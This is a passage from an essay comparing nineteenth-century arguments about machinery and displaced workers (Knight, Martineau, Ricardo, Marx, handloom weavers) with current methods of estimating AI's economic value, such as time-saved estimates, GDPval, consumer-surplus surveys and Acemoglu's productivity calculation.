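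Knight also published Andrew Ure's *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), one of the most enthusiastic defences of the factory. Ure wrote that the constant aim of improvements in machinery was to do without human labour, or to make it cheaper by employing women and children instead of men. This supports the first step of the argument but weakens the last, because if the saving comes from replacing a man with a child, the new job is no use to the man. Edward Baines, a journalist who published a history of the cotton trade in the same year, relied more on the growth of the whole industry, which could hide the decline of a single trade such as handloom weaving.

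### A visit to a Birmingham nail factory

By the middle of the century, writers were describing machines as marvels to readers who would never work at one. In 1851 Harriet Martineau, a popular writer on political economy, described the wonders of nails and screws for *Household Words*, Charles Dickens's weekly magazine. She wrote about several factories for it, including a button works in *What There Is in a Button*. The Great Exhibition in London also displayed nails that summer, according to Guy Sjögren's article on Birmingham's cut-nail trade.

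Martineau was delighted by the speed of the machines. Iron strips fell from the shears at nearly one a second. A boy fed each strip into a machine, and finished nails dropped into a trough. She calculated that one room made 1,040 million nails a year. To make as many, she wrote, Adam Smith's nail-making boys would have needed forges covering the whole site of Birmingham.

They would have needed far less. A boy making 2,300 nails a day, 300 days a year, would make 690,000, so about 1,500 boys could have matched the factory. The Stourbridge district alone had more hand nailers than that in the same year.

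Those nailers, who lived about a dozen miles from Birmingham, do not appear in the article. The version Martineau reprinted in a book ten years later does mention that some tacks "are still made on the anvil", and calls this a humble manufacture left over from old times. Martineau compared the machine with hand work to show how much the machine could do, but she took her hand workers from 1776. Although an article about a factory need not cover its competitors, a reader of this one would not have guessed that tens of thousands of people probably still made nails by hand, or that some had been close to starving nine years earlier.

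Martineau looked closely at the people inside the factories. A "minder", who looked after four nail machines and paid the boys who fed them, kept 50 shillings a week or more, and she scolded such men for saving nothing. At a screw factory nearby, 120 women cut the threads of screws and could earn 10 shillings a week. A locked room on the same premises held a machine for cutting the threads without human hands. Martineau wrote that it must be strange to see, but she didn't ask what the 120 women would do if it worked.

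The same book has a chapter on a mill in the Lake District that made bobbins for the cotton industry. Spinning machines had created a huge demand for bobbins, and landowners planted new woods to meet it. Meanwhile, hand spinning in the local cottages was coming to an end. The machines brought new income to the district, but Martineau accurately described the change as a new source of profit "to those who held land", and most of the women who had spun there owned no woods.

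### Ricardo changes his mind

For most of his career, David Ricardo held much the same view as Knight. In December 1819 the House of Commons debated whether to examine a plan by the mill owner Robert Owen to settle the unemployed in farming communities, where they would dig with spades. Sir William de Crespigny, who proposed the inquiry, said that machinery should always be "made subservient to human labour". Ricardo replied, according to Hansard, that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". He argued that manufacturers might make too much cloth for a time, but would move their capital to something else once cloth became unprofitable.

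Later in the speech he warned members who wanted to spend capital on roads and canals that the money would have to come from some other use. Within eighteen months he applied the same point to machines.

John Barton's *Observations on the circumstances which influence the condition of the labouring classes* (1817) distinguishes circulating capital, which pays wages, from fixed capital, such as buildings and machines. Barton argued that the demand for labour grows only with circulating capital. An employer who spends £1,000 of his wage money on a machine has £1,000 less to spend on workers.

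Barton put this to Ricardo in a letter in 1817, and Ricardo rejected it. Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* describes what happened next. In January 1820 the economist J. R. McCulloch took Barton's side in the *Edinburgh Review*. Ricardo persuaded him otherwise, writing that machinery "never diminishes the demand for labour", and McCulloch published his new opinion in March 1821. Two months later the third edition of Ricardo's *Principles* went on sale, with a chapter in which Ricardo said he had been wrong. McCulloch complained bitterly. Ricardo answered that his new conclusions were as certain as geometry, and that he was astonished not to have seen them earlier.

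Acemoglu and Johnson think events in the cotton trade probably changed Ricardo's mind. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819, and in August 1819 the authorities forcibly broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, an event known as Peterloo. Yet four months later Ricardo was still telling the Commons that machinery was harmless. There is more direct evidence for a smaller cause. A diarist named Mallet recorded that he had raised an objection at Ricardo's dinner table in about 1820, and that Ricardo later told him it had led to the new chapter. The weavers' distress may have made Ricardo more willing to listen.

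Acemoglu and Johnson explain more convincingly why he had been confident before. They quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought that economists had been reassured by the example of spinning, because weaving had quickly taken in the workers whom spinning machines displaced. That was a fair description of parts of Lancashire, but it was wrong for the women in Suffolk or Essex who had spun wool.

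### The capitalist who builds a machine

Ricardo's chapter "On Machinery" centres on the example of a capitalist who has £20,000 and produces food and other necessities. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the remaining £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000. This replaces the £13,000 and leaves a 10 per cent profit of £2,000, which he spends on himself.

The next year he sets half the workers to build a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. He spends his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500. His capital is still £20,000, but the rest of it is in the old buildings and tools and the new machine, so only the £5,500 can pay wages.

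Ricardo didn't give a wage. At £25 a year each, the numbers of workers would be as follows.

| | Before the machine | While building it | With the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Workers, at £25 a year | 520 | 520 | 220 |
| Necessities produced (gross produce) | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit (net produce) | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

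For the capitalist to be as well off as before, the machine has to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year after repairs, enough to cover the £5,500 in wages and the £2,000 profit. He has no reason to mind that total output has halved, but 300 people have lost their jobs.

Ricardo argued that the capitalist has reason to build the machine even if his profit ends up at the same £2,000. The first person to use a machine makes extra profits until competitors copy it. Prices then fall, so the same £2,000 buys more than it used to.

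Ricardo had earlier assumed that a country's gross income must rise whenever its net income does. The example shows that gross income can fall while net income holds steady or even buys more. He therefore concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Ten years later Knight told his readers that the difference between them and people who accepted machinery was "a want of knowledge".

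The table shows a halving in value, which by Ricardo's own distinction need not mean fewer goods. If the machine halved the price of necessities, £7,500 would buy as much of them as £15,000 had before. Ricardo thought every class would then gain. According to the historian of economics Samuel Hollander, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015), Ricardo expected the displaced workers to find employment partly as servants to people whose profits and rents now bought more, and partly through new investment out of savings.

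These savings were Ricardo's main reason for optimism. Because goods were cheaper, the capitalist could live as well as before and put money aside every year, and Ricardo thought the fund for wages would "soon" be larger than ever. But in the example, if the capitalist saved half his £2,000 each year and spent all of that half on wages, he would need seven and a half years to make up the missing £7,500. Ricardo also expected employers to put a growing share of new capital into machines. If half the savings went into machines, the recovery would take fifteen years, though profits on the new capital would shorten it somewhat.

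He added that he had made the change sudden only to make the principle clear. In practice, he said, inventions spread gradually and mostly used new savings instead of money that was already paying wages. He also opposed any attempt to discourage machinery, because capital would go abroad, where it would employ no British workers, and Britain would have to trade goods that took two days' labour for foreign goods that took one.

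### Whether the example holds

Around 1900 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that the example leaves out what the 300 people without work do next. They will offer to work for less. At a lower wage, some employers will profit from hiring them, perhaps using the old hand methods, and whatever they produce adds to output. Competition should therefore keep the country producing as much as it can, although wages may be lower.

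The American economist Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo in the late 1980s, arguing that Wicksell had treated the number of workers as fixed. In Ricardo's theory, population shrinks when wages fall below what a family needs to live on, and with fewer workers, total output can fall after all. This makes the chapter's argument logically sound, but it fits Britain in these years poorly because the population was growing fast.

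Freni and Salvadori, in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found two sets of assumptions that would make Ricardo's original example consistent. Either the machine makes something that is not needed, directly or indirectly, to produce everything else, or it makes a farm product without changing the methods used on the poorest land in cultivation. In both cases the invention leaves the general rate of profit unchanged, as the example requires. Ricardo's result is therefore possible, but it does not follow from every labour-saving machine.

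This debate matters less to the displaced workers than one might think, because Wicksell's correction restores the country's output by cutting their pay. Something close to this happened to the nailers and handloom weavers who stayed in their trades. Their pay fell, but they kept producing, so the country did not lose their output.

### Weavers, Carlyle and Marx

The weavers who petitioned Parliament and gave evidence to its committees argued mostly from their own earnings. They used figures for how much food a week's wages would buy to answer the claim that displaced people would find other work, or would at least gain as buyers. Both sides could use such evidence, however. Peter Gaskell, a surgeon and a critic of the factory system, remarked in *Artisans and Machinery* (1836) that the evidence about factories could support either view. A defender of machinery could reply that the weavers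 had suffered from war, taxes or too many competitors, and for the years before 1810 that reply was largely correct.

In "Signs of the Times" (1829), the essayist Thomas Carlyle described the shuttle dropping from the weaver's fingers into faster iron ones. He accepted that people were better fed and clothed for the same labour, but thought that wealth was gathering into large masses and separating the rich from the poor. His deeper complaint, which cheaper goods could not put right, was that people had come to treat education, religion and politics as machinery too, and had themselves "grown mechanical in head and in heart". He made no claim about wages and offered no figures. He also admired the people who made things. Samuel Smiles took as the motto for *Iron Workers and Tool Makers*, his admiring biographies of engineers, Carlyle's remark that the true epic of the age was "Tools and the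 Man".

Unlike Carlyle, Karl Marx had a theory of who gained. He praised Ricardo for being honest about the aim of the system. Marx wrote in *Theories of Surplus Value* that capitalist production achieves its aim if the surplus grows, even if the total quantity of goods falls. But he thought Ricardo was wrong to leave out the capital that has to be replaced each year.

Marx believed that only labour creates new value. In his view, a machine that costs £1,000 and lasts ten years passes £100 a year on to the goods it makes, which over its lifetime adds up to only what it cost. In the manuscript *Relative Surplus Value* (1861–63), he explained how machines still benefit the employer. Suppose a worker's daily wage buys goods that take six hours to make, and the working day is twelve hours. The employer gets the other six hours as surplus. If machines halve the labour needed to make everything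 the worker buys, three hours cover the same standard of living, and the employer gets nine.

Later economists mostly rejected the idea that only labour creates value, but the argument about shares doesn't need it. That argument depends on whether money wages fall when the things workers buy get cheaper. If they don't, the workers keep the gain. Even if wages did fall, cheaper cloth could not have gained employers much. Clothing took about 8 per cent of a working family's spending, so halving its price would have shortened the six hours by less than fifteen minutes. Employers probably gained more from longer hours, cheaper workers, and having a new machine before their competitors did.

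Marx also made a distinction that is useful against Knight, between workers a machine actually replaces, who used to do the job, and workers it replaces only potentially, who would have been needed to make the same quantity by hand. Knight wrote that copying out 10,000 of his books in a week would take more than 10,000 penmen. Nearly all of these penmen were replaced only potentially, since hardly anyone would have bought the books at £2. Knight's figure therefore shows how productive the printing machine was, but not how many people lost a living.

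### From the nation's gain to the worker's

The defenders of machinery never showed that the displaced workers themselves found other work. That would have required following particular copyists, spinners or weavers after their work ended to learn what they did next and what they earned. Nobody did this, and Babbage was unusual in admitting that the facts were missing. The defenders instead counted the jobs in a trade after it had grown. Such a count can be correct even if every new job went to someone else. For example, few of the men whom power looms displaced got jobs minding them.

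Cheaper clothes didn't make up for weavers' lost wages either. Between 1806 and 1820 a cotton handloom weaver's weekly pay fell by 141 pence. Clothes had cost his family about 19 pence a week, or 8 per cent of the old wage, so even free clothes would have made up less than a seventh of the loss.

The critics' arguments also had gaps. The weavers proved that they had become poor, but not how much of their poverty the power loom had caused. Marx's argument depended on wages falling with prices, but real wages rose in the second half of the century. Ricardo showed that a machine could reduce a country's output and employment, but he gave no example of a trade where this had happened, and British output of cotton cloth was growing very fast when he wrote.

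That growth shows a weakness in Ricardo's reasoning that his opponents shared. He thought that if gross output did not fall, "the situation of all classes will be improved". Cotton output rose many times over, but the handloom weavers were still ruined. Ricardo, like Knight, treated the labouring class as one person who loses a job at the loom and takes another somewhere else. In 1820, a fifty-year-old weaver in a village near Colne might lose the old job and a fifteen-year-old girl in Stockport get the new one.

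## How claims that AI creates value are calculated

Charles Knight worked out what his book would have cost if copyists had written it by hand, and some of today's figures for AI come from the same kind of calculation. Others come from asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI, adding up what companies spend on it, or asking managers whether it has helped. The results range from almost no effect to a doubling of productivity growth, partly because the methods measure different kinds of value. Most of the figures concern generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request.

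### Time saved on each task

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, analysed 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. It had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the user took with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 per cent.

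To get a figure for the whole country, Anthropic matched the tasks to a US government list of what people in each occupation do. It weighted each task by its share of working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all wages. Tasks that never came up in the conversations counted as unchanged. Claude put writing and maintaining code at 23 per cent of a programmer's time. If programmers earn 2 per cent of all wages and AI lets them write code five times as fast, the country's output per hour rises by 0.02 × 0.23 × 1.61, or 0.74 per cent, where 1.61 is the natural logarithm of five. Anthropic added up all such gains, spread them over ten years, and got 1.8 per cent a year, which would double the growth rate since 2019.

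As with nails, the logarithm is the right measure if spending stays the same as the price falls, which here means that employers would want five times as much code. If they want only as much as before, they save 80 per cent of the time and the gain is about half as large, so productivity would rise by about 10 per cent over ten years instead of 20.

Anthropic's figure leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. Controlled trials, many of them with older systems, have mostly found savings of 14 to 56 per cent, and in some cases AI slowed people down. Claude's time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, their rank correlation with the true times was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. A value of 1 would mean the estimates put the tasks in exactly the right order. Anthropic later allowed for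 tasks that Claude fails at, and according to The Decoder, a technology news site, this roughly halved the 1.8 per cent.

Anthropic also assumed that every employer would adopt AI within ten years, which may be too optimistic and make the estimate too high. Its assumption that AI would not improve in that time is already false, and makes the estimate too low.

The figure of $55 a task has the same weakness as Knight's calculation about copyists, because many users would never have hired a professional. The national figure is sounder on this point, since it weights tasks by wages that employers actually pay.

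### AI's work against a professional's

A second method compares finished work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People in these occupations work mostly on computers and together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The average task takes seven hours. Each task's dollar value is the hours it takes multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage.

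For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI's work with a person's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best system of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the person's or better in 47.6 per cent of cases. Two graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

A score of 47.6 per cent does not mean that AI saves 47.6 per cent of the cost, because someone still has to check the work, and the GDPval graders needed more than an hour for each comparison. If checking a seven-hour task takes one hour, and the professional redoes the task whenever the AI's version is worse, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or 4.7 hours, which saves a third of the time. The saving would be larger if the professional could repair a poor draft, and smaller if the check missed serious errors.

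The test also made the work easier than it is in an office. Each request came with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and AI did worse when the instructions left things out. The test excluded all manual work and any tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or on unwritten knowledge. The $3 trillion is therefore the pay of people in these occupations, and AI could do only some of what they are paid for. Even for tasks that AI can do, the old wage is a poor guide to value once the new method is common, just as a hand nailer's pay is a poor guide to the value of machine-made nails.

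AI has improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new system scored 72.6 per cent on one test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task, while an earlier system scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. But OpenAI published no GDPval result for the new system, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

In newer, more demanding tests, the research organisation Epoch AI gave AI systems its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. The two best systems averaged 65 per cent in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a follow-up article, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested six systems in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its general index of AI ability, and that none met its standard for an employee.

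On another test, GDPx, the best system scored 12 per cent when the test launched in November. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. Their method suits an investor who wants to know where AI companies will find revenue, but GDPval's is better for estimating how much ordinary paid work AI could do.

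### What users would accept to give AI up

Most people pay nothing for AI, so neither wages nor prices show what it is worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, therefore asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would go without all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value, which came to $124.50 a month. Consumer surplus for the year is then

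$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. The latest figure is about half a per cent of US GDP. By comparison, if nails had been a tenth of their price in 1810, Americans buying the same quantity would have saved 0.36 per cent of GDP.

A small group of people accounts for much of the $172 billion. Half of the users would have given up AI for $11.48 a month or less, and if every user valued it at $11.48, the total would be $16 billion. But 12 per cent would not have given it up for $500 a month. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 to the average of $124.50. They may well value AI at more than $500, which would make $172 billion too low. However, the question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake.

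People also tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend asking users what they would accept to give up AI on the grounds that they already have access to it. But this measures something different from consumer surplus as usually defined, which is based on what buyers would have paid.

Payment records show much lower spending. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card data for 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9 per cent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. A free service can be worth a lot to people who would not pay for a better one, so low spending does not contradict the survey. But a quarter of the people surveyed had a paid subscription, while the card data suggest that only about one AI user in twenty does, given that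 56 per cent of adults use AI. Employers' subscriptions must explain some of the difference, but the survey may also have reached unusually keen users.

Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, so part of what they valued was the time it saved them on the job. Adding consumer surplus to a productivity estimate would count the value of that time twice. Some of these respondents might also have wanted compensation for falling behind colleagues who kept AI, and that part of the value would disappear if everyone gave up AI at the same time.

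### GDP and productivity

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025 (reported in Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*, though the article's summary says only that AI "could be" driving that much. Yet in November Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

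The 92 per cent is an accounting figure, the increase in one kind of spending divided by the increase in GDP. It doesn't show how much GDP would have grown without that spending. Furman himself said at the time that other industries would have grown more in that case, perhaps enough to make up half the difference.

Furman calculated the 0.3 per cent by running the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. He assumed that three-quarters of this went on imports, mostly computers. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so that left about 0.3 per cent. The model also allows for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing. When Furman added the rise in share prices, which leads shareholders to spend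 more, the effect on GDP came to 0.6 per cent.

Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, used different assumptions and reached a different estimate, about 0.5 per cent for the second quarter of 2025. They counted a wider range of spending, including software and research, and compared it with a different trend.

None of these figures measures what AI does for the people who use it. Suppose a mill owner spends £1,000 on a nail machine from a local workshop. GDP rises by £1,000 that year even if the machine never cuts a nail. If the machine comes from abroad, the purchase adds nothing to GDP that year, even though the machine may make cheap nails for the next twenty years. Investment is a cost the owner hopes to recover. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) puts the projected cost of the AI buildout at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Furman left gains from using AI out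 of his simulation because the signs of them were "debatable and not large".

Those gains should eventually appear as higher output per hour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small effects so far and concluded that the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, quotes Furman's rough guess that AI may have added half a percentage point in total since 2019. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov says he can find no AI effect in multifactor productivity, which he calculates has fallen in 2026.

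The statistics could miss a real gain. When a free service answers a question that someone used to pay for, GDP goes down.

### What firms report

Managers may see effects that national statistics miss. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years. The average reported gain over that period was 0.29 per cent. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 per cent.

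The researchers calculated these percentages from executives' choices among five answers. They counted a small effect (under 5 per cent) as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent, so a firm that had doubled its productivity would count as 7.5 per cent. For the next three years, 12 per cent of executives expected a large gain. If those gains averaged 15 per cent, the overall average would be 2.3 per cent instead of 1.4. Furman thinks that about a tenth of firms have already learned to use AI well and gained a lot from it, so counting large gains as 7.5 per cent could make the average too low.

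The survey has strengths that many others lack. The researchers recruited executives through central banks and checked who they were. They also found that the executives' past forecasts of their firms' sales and employment had been fairly accurate, although forecasting the effect of a new technology is harder.

People Matters reports that in a 2026 survey of 4,454 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, 56 per cent had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12 per cent had seen both. It also describes a survey of white-collar workers in which answers differed by seniority, with 19 per cent of executives but only 2 per cent of non-managers saying that AI saved them more than 12 hours a week.

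A firm's revenue can also overstate or understate the value AI creates. A company that uses AI to win customers from a rival reports a gain, but the country may have gained nothing. If all the firms in an industry use AI to cut their costs and then lower their prices, they may report no increase in revenue or profit, and their customers get the whole benefit.

### Acemoglu's estimate and its inputs

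The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used Hulten's theorem, by which the gain to the economy is the share of work that AI affects multiplied by the cost saving on that work. He assumed that AI could help with about 20 per cent of work, and that using it would be worth the cost within ten years in 23 per cent of those cases, or 4.6 per cent of all work. He averaged the results of two early experiments to estimate a saving of 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on them is 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a rise in multifactor productivity of 0.66 per cent over the ten years.

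Each of these inputs describes AI as it was around 2023. The next table changes two of them and keeps the rest of the calculation the same.

| Share of work affected | Saving on labour | Rise in multifactor productivity over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 per cent (Acemoglu) | 27 per cent (Acemoglu) | 0.66 per cent |
| 4.6 per cent | 80 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 27 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
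| 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 4.3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

The share of work is the input that has most clearly changed. Acemoglu's 23 per cent depends on what AI costs to use, and that cost has fallen fast. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched its GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The 20 per cent is out of date too, because AI can now do many tasks it could not do in 2023.

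Adoption has also grown. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), a press release from a technology industry association, reports that 75 per cent of American adults have tried generative AI, up from 45 per cent two years earlier, and that 30 per cent use it every day. In Britain the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent within a year. But the executives in Yotzov's survey themselves used it for only an hour and a half a week, so much of this use is still light.

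The saving is less certain. The 80 per cent in the table is Anthropic's figure, which comes from Claude's own estimates and leaves out checking. A saving of 40 per cent has better support because it falls within the range found in the controlled trials.

Acemoglu's limit of 0.66 per cent now looks too low. If Furman's guess of half a point since 2019 is right, AI has already produced a large part of that amount, although his guess is for output per hour, a slightly different measure. American executives expect a good deal more than 0.66 per cent within three years. How far the limit falls short depends on how much of the country's work AI will take on. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* similarly says that forecasts generally differ more in their assumptions than in their data.

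### The case for much larger effects

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. Some economists, who study what they call transformative AI, think even this could be far too low. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026), covers this subject.

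Much of the disagreement is about the work that AI will not be able to do. Suppose the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and AI does a share s of it in no time at all. People then have to do only the rest, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If s is 20 per cent, output per hour can rise by at most a quarter, however good AI is at its share. The maximum is a doubling at 50 per cent and a tenfold rise at 90 per cent, and it grows without limit as s approaches 100 per cent. Acemoglu's estimate assumes that s stays small. The same arithmetic allows an enormous gain if AI does nearly all work, including physical work through robots.

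Faster research could add to this. Research is a small part of GDP, so speeding it up counts for little under Hulten's theorem, but a discovery can improve every other industry for decades. As evidence that AI is already speeding up research, Carollo and colleagues cite, among other things, the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. People could also make more AI workers by building more computers, so the number of workers would no longer limit output.

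The main argument against very fast growth is that the remaining work becomes a bottleneck, as heading nails by hand did for decades. Anthropic found that the time saved varies widely even between tasks in the same occupation, which is how such a bottleneck would start. Laboratory experiments, construction and permits may also take as long as before. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, and rejects the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

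The small effects measured so far are some evidence against a sudden jump, but they can't be used to predict what would happen if AI could do nearly everything, because surveys and statistics only describe how past systems were used.

### Who keeps the gain

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated what share of the gains from new technology in the United States since 1948 had gone to innovators as extra profit. His estimate is usually quoted as about 2 per cent, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at around 3. Nearly all the rest went to buyers, mostly through lower prices.

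The inventor's share is so small because competitors copy an invention while the gain from it continues. Suppose an invention saves the country $100 million a year for twenty years. The inventor keeps $7 million in the first year, and competition then cuts that income by a fifth each year. In total, the inventor collects about $35 million of the $2 billion saved, or less than 2 per cent.

The figures for consumer AI look similar at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put global consumer revenue for 2025 at $14.2 billion. Even if Americans had paid all of it, it would be only about 8 per cent of the total value to American users, which is what they paid plus their $172 billion surplus. Profit would be smaller still, because the companies have to pay for computers and electricity. But the revenue figure is an outside forecast from July 2025, and the surplus depends heavily on the one user in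 eight who refused $500. Neither figure includes what businesses pay for AI or gain from it.

Competition is a better reason to expect buyers to keep most of the gain. Egan and colleagues found that only 20 to 45 per cent of paying customers stay with the same AI provider for a year, and that many switch when a rival releases a better system. They conclude that consumers will probably keep a large share of the surplus unless one company's systems become much better than its rivals'. Companies can also choose open-source systems, which anyone may download and run. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that these cost 90 per cent less than closed systems of the same ability.

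Competition among AI companies does not stop their suppliers from making large profits. American spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, nearly five times the estimated consumer surplus. Much of it goes to makers of chips and other hardware, who are paid whether or not AI turns out to be useful. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has made memory chips and other inputs more expensive. Part of the suppliers' profit therefore comes from scarcity, like the water owner's income in Lauderdale's example, and other buyers of memory chips are worse off.

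Shareholders seem to expect AI companies to keep more than 2 per cent of the value they create. Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared, and their combined value has more than tripled. Their share prices could be reasonable if the total gain from AI will be so large that even a small share is a fortune, or if these companies can hold off competitors for longer than past innovators did. Otherwise the shares are overpriced. We can't tell which from Nordhaus's figure, because it is an average over half a century, and some companies in that time kept far more than 2 per cent.

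The workers' share of the gain is the hardest part to find in any of these figures. A person who finishes a report in half the time may go home early, get a raise, or have to write two reports, and Anthropic's method counts all three as the same gain. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who looked for effects of AI chatbots on Danish workers' earnings up to 2024 and found almost none.

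## How far nails and cloth are a guide to AI

Few studies yet measure how AI affects workers' pay, so people often use history to predict its effects, but they draw opposite conclusions from the same machines.

### Reassurance and warning

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" that nobody looks back and wishes to be a lamplighter. He added that a lamplighter who could see the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That is probably true, but he is comparing lamplighters with people born long after electric light replaced them. He leaves out what the lamplighters did after they were replaced, which someone whose job is at risk would want to know.

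An article on Econlib, an economics website, made a similar case in early 2026 using textile wages. It puts the average textile wage in 1800 at about 25 shillings a week, or £4,767 a year in today's money, and compares this with the £29,000 a skilled textile worker earns now.

The comparison starts at the height of the weaving boom and leaves out the fall that followed. By 1830 the average handloom weaver earned just over 6 shillings a week. Someone who took up the trade at twenty in 1800 was fifty by then, and later rises came too late to help. The sixfold rise also can't be mainly due to textile machines. A reader, Matthias, pointed out in a comment on the article that waiters and violinists are about as productive as they were a century ago, yet their pay has risen a great deal. Employers in every trade have to pay enough to keep people from leaving for another one.

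The article makes a better argument about time. Washing machines freed women from hours of laundry, and many of them took paid jobs. The author expects AI to free time for new work too, but admits to not knowing what that work will be. Long-term evidence gives this some support. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans in 2018 worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940, although those 78 years are longer than a person's career.

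Acemoglu and Johnson use the history as a warning about AI. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of their research, says that AI may raise average productivity but workers are not guaranteed to share the gain, and that employers could also use AI to watch workers more closely.

The summary also simplifies the history by blaming the fall in weavers' wages on the power loom, though much of the fall came before the loom was common. The earlier fall supports a different warning, that machines can create a boom in work that is easy to enter, and pay can then collapse because too many people enter it.

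Something similar could happen to the people AI companies pay to write and grade examples for their systems. Esposito and Zhang cite a press report that one supplier pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each. Much of this work needs expert knowledge, which should protect pay better than skill at weaving did.

### What people mean by "Luddite"

In *Get with the times*, a feature for the American broadcaster NPR, Bowman (2026) describes "Luddite" as often a derogatory term for "digital dinosaurs and technophobes". The insult doesn't fit the Nottinghamshire knitters, who worked at machines all day and broke other people's machines in disputes over wages and poor-quality stockings. It fits the Yorkshire croppers slightly better, since they wanted to keep a machine out, but they had good reason to think the machine would end their trade.

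In a 2021 essay, "I'm a Luddite. You should be one too", the technology researcher Jathan Sadowski argues that the Luddites objected to how factory owners used technology, not to technology itself. This fits the knitters but not the croppers. Esposito and Zhang make the opposite mistake. They put the Luddites of 1811 first in a list of people who thought machines would make human labour redundant, though the knitters who broke frames that year objected to how the machines were used.

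### Quality and price

A two-inch nail does much the same job however it was made. There were exceptions, such as the early cut nails that snapped when carpenters bent them over, but carpenters found out at once. A report or program from an AI system can look finished and still contain a mistake that only an expert would notice.

The cost of using AI therefore has to include checking. Esposito and Zhang give a formula for this. Suppose a task takes a person one hour at a wage of w. With AI, the firm pays c for computing, including failed attempts, and someone spends v hours checking and correcting the result. AI is cheaper if

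c + vw < w, or c < (1 − v)w

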